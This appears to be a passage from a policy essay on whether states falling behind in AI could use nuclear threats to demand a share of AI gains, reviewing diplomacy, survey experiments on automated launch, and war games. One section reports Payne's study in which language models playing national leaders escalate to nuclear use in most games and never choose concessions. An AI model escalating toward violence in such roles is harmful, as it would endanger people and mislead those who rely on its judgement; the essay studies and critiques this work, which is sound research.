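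### What states behind in AI asked for in 2025 and 2026

Britain has made the most ambitious recent request for a say over AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Under the compact, humans would be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. It also aims to keep AI useful to the public and away from bad actors. The independent checks would come fairly close to a right of inspection.

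Britain is relying on diplomacy and expertise to get this. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and presenting itself as an honest broker. Burnham's announcement does not mention nuclear weapons. A British nuclear threat against Washington would be absurd, as Britain's submarines carry missiles from a stockpile shared with the United States. The weakness of Britain's approach is that the leaders can decline. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

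France has sought investment more than votes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned private spending, much of it foreign. He advertised the country's plentiful nuclear electricity to companies building data centres, but did not use its nuclear weapons as leverage. India, which co-chaired the summit, asked for wider access to AI for poorer countries, and raised the issue again at its own summit in New Delhi a year later. Pakistan has offered surplus electricity to data centres. In September 2025 it told the Security Council that military AI was a danger to stability and called for international limits on it. In July 2025 Russia, China and India joined the other BRICS members in calling for AI rules made through the United Nations and fairer access to the technology.

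China won a concession through trade pressure. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That summer Washington lifted new curbs on chip-design software as part of a deal to restore the supply. A nuclear-armed state behind the leader had successfully used compellence over technology that matters for AI. China could withstand its own losses from the restrictions until Washington complied, but it could not have withstood the consequences of a nuclear attack.

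Russia has few such goods to withhold. It turned first to China, which was also behind in AI. At the start of 2025 President Putin told his government and Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with Beijing. An American offer later came closer to giving Russia a share of AI gains. It was part of a 28-point draft peace plan for Ukraine that an American and a Russian envoy had worked on together, and that leaked in November 2025. The plan included long-term economic cooperation in fields such as AI and data centres, and an invitation to rejoin the G8.

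Under the draft, Russia would have received these benefits for ending a conventional war. Its nuclear weapons contributed at most indirectly, by helping to keep NATO forces out of the war that Moscow could offer to end. Bargaining this way had taken nearly four years of fighting and produced only a draft plan.

No government cited its arsenal in these public requests as a reason to agree, though a private threat would not appear in speeches and communiqués.

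## Survey experiments, laboratory games and simulated crises

No state has used a nuclear threat to demand a share of another state's income, but researchers can invent similar disputes and see how people respond. Assigning threats at random also avoids the selection effect in counts of past threats, because the people who face the more frightening version are on average no more stubborn than the rest. But participants don't risk losing a city, so the results are better evidence about which features of a threat make people more willing to yield than about how often a government would yield.

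### Handing the launch to a machine

An automated launch system, which fires without a further human decision, would come close to the irrevocable binding that Ellsberg described. The Soviet Union built a partial version during the Cold War, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer still had to act, and the system's purpose was retaliation.

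In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether fully automating nuclear launch would help an aggressor. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Every respondent read a vague warning from President Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces, then an explicit one promising to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In one version humans kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

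Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to 800 British citizens in September 2023, to about 1,060 more in February 2024 and to 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each citizen read one of the two explicit versions, while the members of parliament read both in random order.

Making the threat explicit strengthened it even without automation. In the first survey, the share of citizens who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit one, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation then raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an increase of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, presumably the second survey. Automation also made citizens more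 willing to back down in the first survey, but this effect was not statistically significant in the second.

The members of parliament reacted less strongly.

| Members of parliament, average answer | Vague warning | Explicit, humans decide | Explicit, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
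| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The members did not find the automated threat more believable, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine would decide, equivalent to ten or eleven people in the sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some members were less sure of their estimates when the technology was new and nobody could reason with it. Others may have felt they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation would make one part of compellence easier, because a government might find it less humiliating to yield to a machine than to a rival.

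The survey is better evidence about deterrence than about compellence. In its scenario, Russia demands that NATO refrain from something it has not yet done. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that one could also call this compellence, since NATO would have to abandon an existing promise to defend Estonia. Either way, the members of parliament could comply by holding back, without giving Russia anything.

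The percentages also cannot go directly into the formula for critical risk. In the first worked example, the leader gives way at any risk above 5%. The members of parliament put the risk at seven or eight times that, yet an explicit threat moved their average answer by only half a point or less. They may have cared a lot about Estonia, or thought the use of "at least one" weapon would be much less terrible than a full nuclear war. A rich government might give up a modest sum far more readily than it would abandon an ally, but it would also have more reason to doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over the money.

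### A machine that waits for a payment

In Schelling's terms, the Russian machine in the scenario is a deterrent, because it fires if NATO does something. A machine built to collect money would be a tool of compellence and would have to fire if the leading state did nothing, which is very dangerous. A deterrent machine can sit idle for decades if both sides leave it alone, but a collecting machine would bring the two states close to war on every payment date, and a bank holiday or a frozen account could start one.

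The machine would also need a way to tell whether the leader had paid. No sensor can detect a tenth of a country's AI income the way radar detects a missile, so the machine would have to rely on company accounts that the leader's own firms and tax officials produce, and on a definition of AI income that the two governments would surely dispute. The laggard could avoid much of this difficulty by demanding a fixed quantity of gold, delivered to its own vaults. Enforcing a veto would be almost impossible to automate, because deciding whether the leader had respected it would take judgement.

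Even with a perfect machine that was certain to fire if the leader refused, the threat would be a bad gamble unless the laggard were more than 95% sure that the leader would give in. In the first British survey, 45% of citizens still wanted to cross Russia's line after an explicit nuclear threat. This result gives a laggard little reason to be that confident, although public opinion doesn't measure the probability that a government would refuse.

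Automation could in principle solve this by fixing the risk of war at a low level. A computer could draw a random number and launch one time in a hundred. The rich leader in the worked example loses only 0.5 by paying, so it should pay to avoid a 1% risk of losing 100. If it refused, the laggard's expected loss would be only 1.

In practice the laggard would not know the machine's real odds. Schwartz and Horowitz point to early-warning systems that reported false attacks, the flight-control software behind fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the automated trading that contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". A third state might also use hackers to set off the system and start a war between two of its enemies. If such faults added a 1% chance of an accidental launch each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 18%.

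An accident risk of 1% a year might not deter the laggard, since its average yearly loss would be 1 and the payment is worth 5. The risk would do more to weaken the bargain, because the leader would face the same risk whether or not it paid. The machine has to stay on to enforce the next payment. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma again, and it would give the leader a strong reason to spend its money on disabling the machine.

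The leader might also not believe that the machine exists. In the survey, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that it did, which removed the hardest part of the laggard's task. A real government would be very reluctant to show its rival the program, since the rival might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, every state has a reason to pretend that it has automated. Schwartz and Horowitz think that political leaders could still make the claim fairly believable by publicly staking their reputations on it, and that even a small chance that it is true might be enough to worry the target. They expect the claim to be most convincing from a state that is losing a war, or from an autocrat who does not trust the army.

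AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues instead that autocrats are even less inclined than elected leaders to hand nuclear decisions to anyone or anything. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

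The two views can be reconciled. An autocrat may well prefer a machine to a disloyal general, but a machine that enforces a demand for payment would take the decision to fire away from the autocrat, in peacetime and for the sake of income. Dead Hand was designed for use when the leaders were already dead. The leading state would therefore probably not believe a laggard that claimed to have automated a demand for money, and the laggard could prove its claim only by letting the machine fire.

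In the first survey, citizens who had read an explicit threat, automated or not, also saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to increase military spending significantly and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for a state that hopes to be paid every year, because better defences would let the leading state stop paying sooner.

### Believing that the demands will stop

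In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that weak assurances help explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway.

They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 American adults, who played policy advisers in an imagined 2025 crisis. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if not. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with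 Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents rated the credibility of the threat and the assurance on five-point scales. Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance about 0.34 points more credible and had no measurable effect on the credibility of the threat, but it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

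Greater power therefore made the threat more convincing and the assurance less convincing, but on balance it made respondents less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues warn that this balance may not hold everywhere. Respondents in their scenario started out unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for power to make it more convincing. If a target already believes the threat, more power could do little except make the assurance less convincing.

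A laggard is losing relative power. If this has the opposite effects to gaining power, its promise to stop becomes slightly easier to believe and its threat considerably harder to believe, so on balance its coercion is less likely to work.

The result about reputation is more useful, because a laggard could build a record of restraint without weakening its threat. China might have some chance of doing so. Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, so its record would show a leader the opposite of the Vietnamese example. Yearly payments could slowly build trust if the laggard never raised its demands, but the leader would have to make the first payment before that trust existed.

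This scenario resembles the letter in that the demand is plainly compellent and the countries involved are the most likely AI leader and its nearest rival. It differs in that China threatens harassment at sea, which it could carry out and sustain without unbearable losses, and demands only a single act of recognition. Fear of further demands would probably influence a government more if it were asked to pay every year.

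### Weapons, trade and a divided prize

Unlike the survey respondents, participants in economics experiments can win and lose real money. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) simulated a small nuclear standoff this way in *Arms Races and Conflict*. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve, both players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend a dollar on a weapon, called a rocket, and another 1.50 to strike.

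When the player with more rockets struck, the victim lost all earlier lottery winnings, kept only a tenth of later ones and could never strike back. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both. Attackers never gained anything by striking, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would never have bought a rocket.

Players bought many rockets. In the basic version of the game, one player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those 17 pairs ended in a strike. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, stayed level and never struck. Abbink and colleagues then gave one player in each of 30 new pairs a head start of half a rocket, and 21 of those pairs (70%) ended in a strike.

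This pattern resembles the commitment problem. A player who is ahead by half a rocket may be behind next round, and neither player can promise not to use an advantage. Of the 21 strikes, the player with the head start launched nine at once and eight after a delay. In the other four, the player who had started behind overtook the opponent and struck. Fifteen of the strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had reached a gap of at least one and a half. On this small scale, a narrow lead that either side might lose was more dangerous than a wide one. The game does not isolate the effect of shifting power, though, because both players chose how fast to arm.

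A laggard with a second-strike capability is like the players with equal rockets, however few warheads it has, because a strike would ruin both sides. The pairs in which one player had a head start correspond to a leader that can disarm its rival. Their results are therefore a warning about what might follow if AI undermined the laggard's deterrent, but we can learn little from them about a laggard whose deterrent still works.

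Trade made the unequal pairs much more peaceful. In a further version, one player again had the head start, but in every round the two could also divide seven dollars if they agreed on the shares within a minute. If they failed to agree, each kept only the lottery winnings. A strike ended the trading for good. Only 7 of 26 pairs (26.9%) ended in a strike. The experiment cannot show whether the players kept the peace because war had become more expensive or because successful bargaining every round built up trust.

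The bargaining is also the closest this section comes to testing whether weapons can win a larger share. Bargains ended in an equal split 89.3% of the time, and the head start made no measurable difference to what players demanded, although Abbink and colleagues had thought that players might buy rockets partly to get better terms. Each extra rocket went with a demand about three cents higher, but that link was statistically weak. A rocket bought in the first round would have earned back about 37 cents of its one-dollar price over the remaining rounds.

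The weaker players' power to withhold consent was more useful than a rocket, because neither player could receive any of the seven dollars unless both agreed. A state that has fallen behind in AI usually lacks this power, because the leader can earn its AI income without that state's consent. The exception is a state that supplies something the leader needs, such as China, which restricted rare earth exports in 2025. An equal split was also an obvious answer in the game because neither player had done more than the other to earn the money, whereas a leader would insist that its own companies had produced the gains.

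Some of the peace may come from the students' politeness. They played for about an hour, for modest sums and under strict anonymity. They could not talk or send messages, so no player could tell another "give me five dollars or I strike."

Secrecy also had a large effect. When players could not see how many rockets the other had, only 3 of 29 pairs ended in a strike, although one player had secretly got ahead in 16 of the 29. The uncertainty was evidently enough to keep players from attacking. A laggard can benefit from this by hiding its submarines and staying vague about the size of its arsenal. To extract a payment, it would have to do roughly the reverse, since the British surveys suggest that explicit threats work better.

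### Language models as heads of government

AI language models can talk and play out a long crisis at little cost. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play each other in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

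Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had thirty options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. At the nuclear levels, an accident might replace the chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

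The threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from public hints to strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. After a nuclear weapon was actually used, the opponent de-escalated 18% of the time. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe and once because Gemini chose it.

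Eight of the thirty options were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to pull its forces back to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. The models therefore de-escalated only by reducing violence, without giving the opponent anything.

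GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost every game. With one, it typically went beyond threatening the other side's cities, and it won 75% of games. This may be a warning to the laggard, because any compellent demand needs a deadline. But the deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, the model learned that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of its government, and it was instructed that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

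There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to governments, though they would be alarming for a laggard if they did. The first is that the game's rules penalized concessions. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and territory decided the winner. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would set off a cascade of defections or challenges. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede, even if it might do so in other settings.

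The rules also did not let the two sides divide the prize. In the scenario closest to a lagging state's demand for a share of AI gains, they competed for the world's last accessible deposits of rare earths. The side holding more territory after fifteen turns took everything, so a losing model could not offer to end the crisis in return for a tenth of the minerals.

To judge what nuclear threats added, we would also want to compare the 25% figure with how often the same opponents backed off after a conventional move. The 20% success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear-armed challengers is not a good comparison, because they counted only targets that met every demand without a fight, while Payne counted any step down in violence.

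The models' behaviour does not match the human record very well either. Governments have fought and threatened each other since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and both leaders made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models handled a US-China crisis more aggressively than human national security experts did. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The calibration looks poor on whether leaders use nuclear weapons and whether they ever concede, the two points that matter most to a laggard.

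OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models, as Payne expected. The three models behaved very differently from one another, so there is little reason to assume that their successors would play as they did.

Another objection, from AI Frontiers, is that the study imagines a decision no leader would ever give to a machine. That is a fair reply to the headlines about bloodthirsty AI, but Payne wanted to use language models to study crises and was not proposing to put them in charge of nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, makes the more relevant complaint that abstract games between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

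Keay tried to improve on this by giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then running hundreds of simulations of specific wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. States tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their own survival was in doubt. Nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining amid severe damage. Keay reports reaching similar conclusions from exercises with people. This offers some reassurance, but the agreement may partly reflect the human war game material given to the model.

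Keay's pattern matches the American assessment of Russia in the autumn of 2022. A state that had fallen behind in AI and only wanted money could create such a moment by starting a conventional war, but then the war would give its nuclear threat force, and the AI income would be one of many items in the settlement.

### An experiment that would test the letter

Each of these studies contains part of the laggard's demand.

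| Study | Threat | What the other side had to do | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Nuclear | Hold back from an attack | An ally's territory |
| Cebul and colleagues | Harassment at sea | Recognise a claim | Islands |
| Abbink and colleagues | Ruin, but nobody could say so | Agree on a division | Money |
| Payne | Nuclear | Give way in a crisis | Territory or minerals, usually all or nothing |

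None of these studies varies only whether a nuclear demand is deterrent or compellent. Comparing the British and American surveys cannot isolate the effect of that difference, because they also differ in the weapon, the country, the prize and the questions asked. None of the studies combines a nuclear threat with a demand for a share of another country's income.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Two groups of officials or legislators would read about the same two states, arsenals and disputed yearly sum. One group would read that the leader already pays the sum and that the laggard threatens a nuclear crisis if the payments stop. The other would read that the leader has never paid and that the laggard threatens the same crisis unless payments begin. Only the status quo would differ, so it would account for any difference in the groups' willingness to pay. Ohnishi's test uses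 the status quo to distinguish deterrence from compellence, and loss aversion predicts that it should matter.

Further versions could replace the fixed sum with a tenth of AI income or a veto, or let the leader keep the payment secret. Respondents would still have nothing at stake, but their answers could show whether officials resist a demand for money because it is compellent, because they expect another demand next year, or because they do not believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war for the money.
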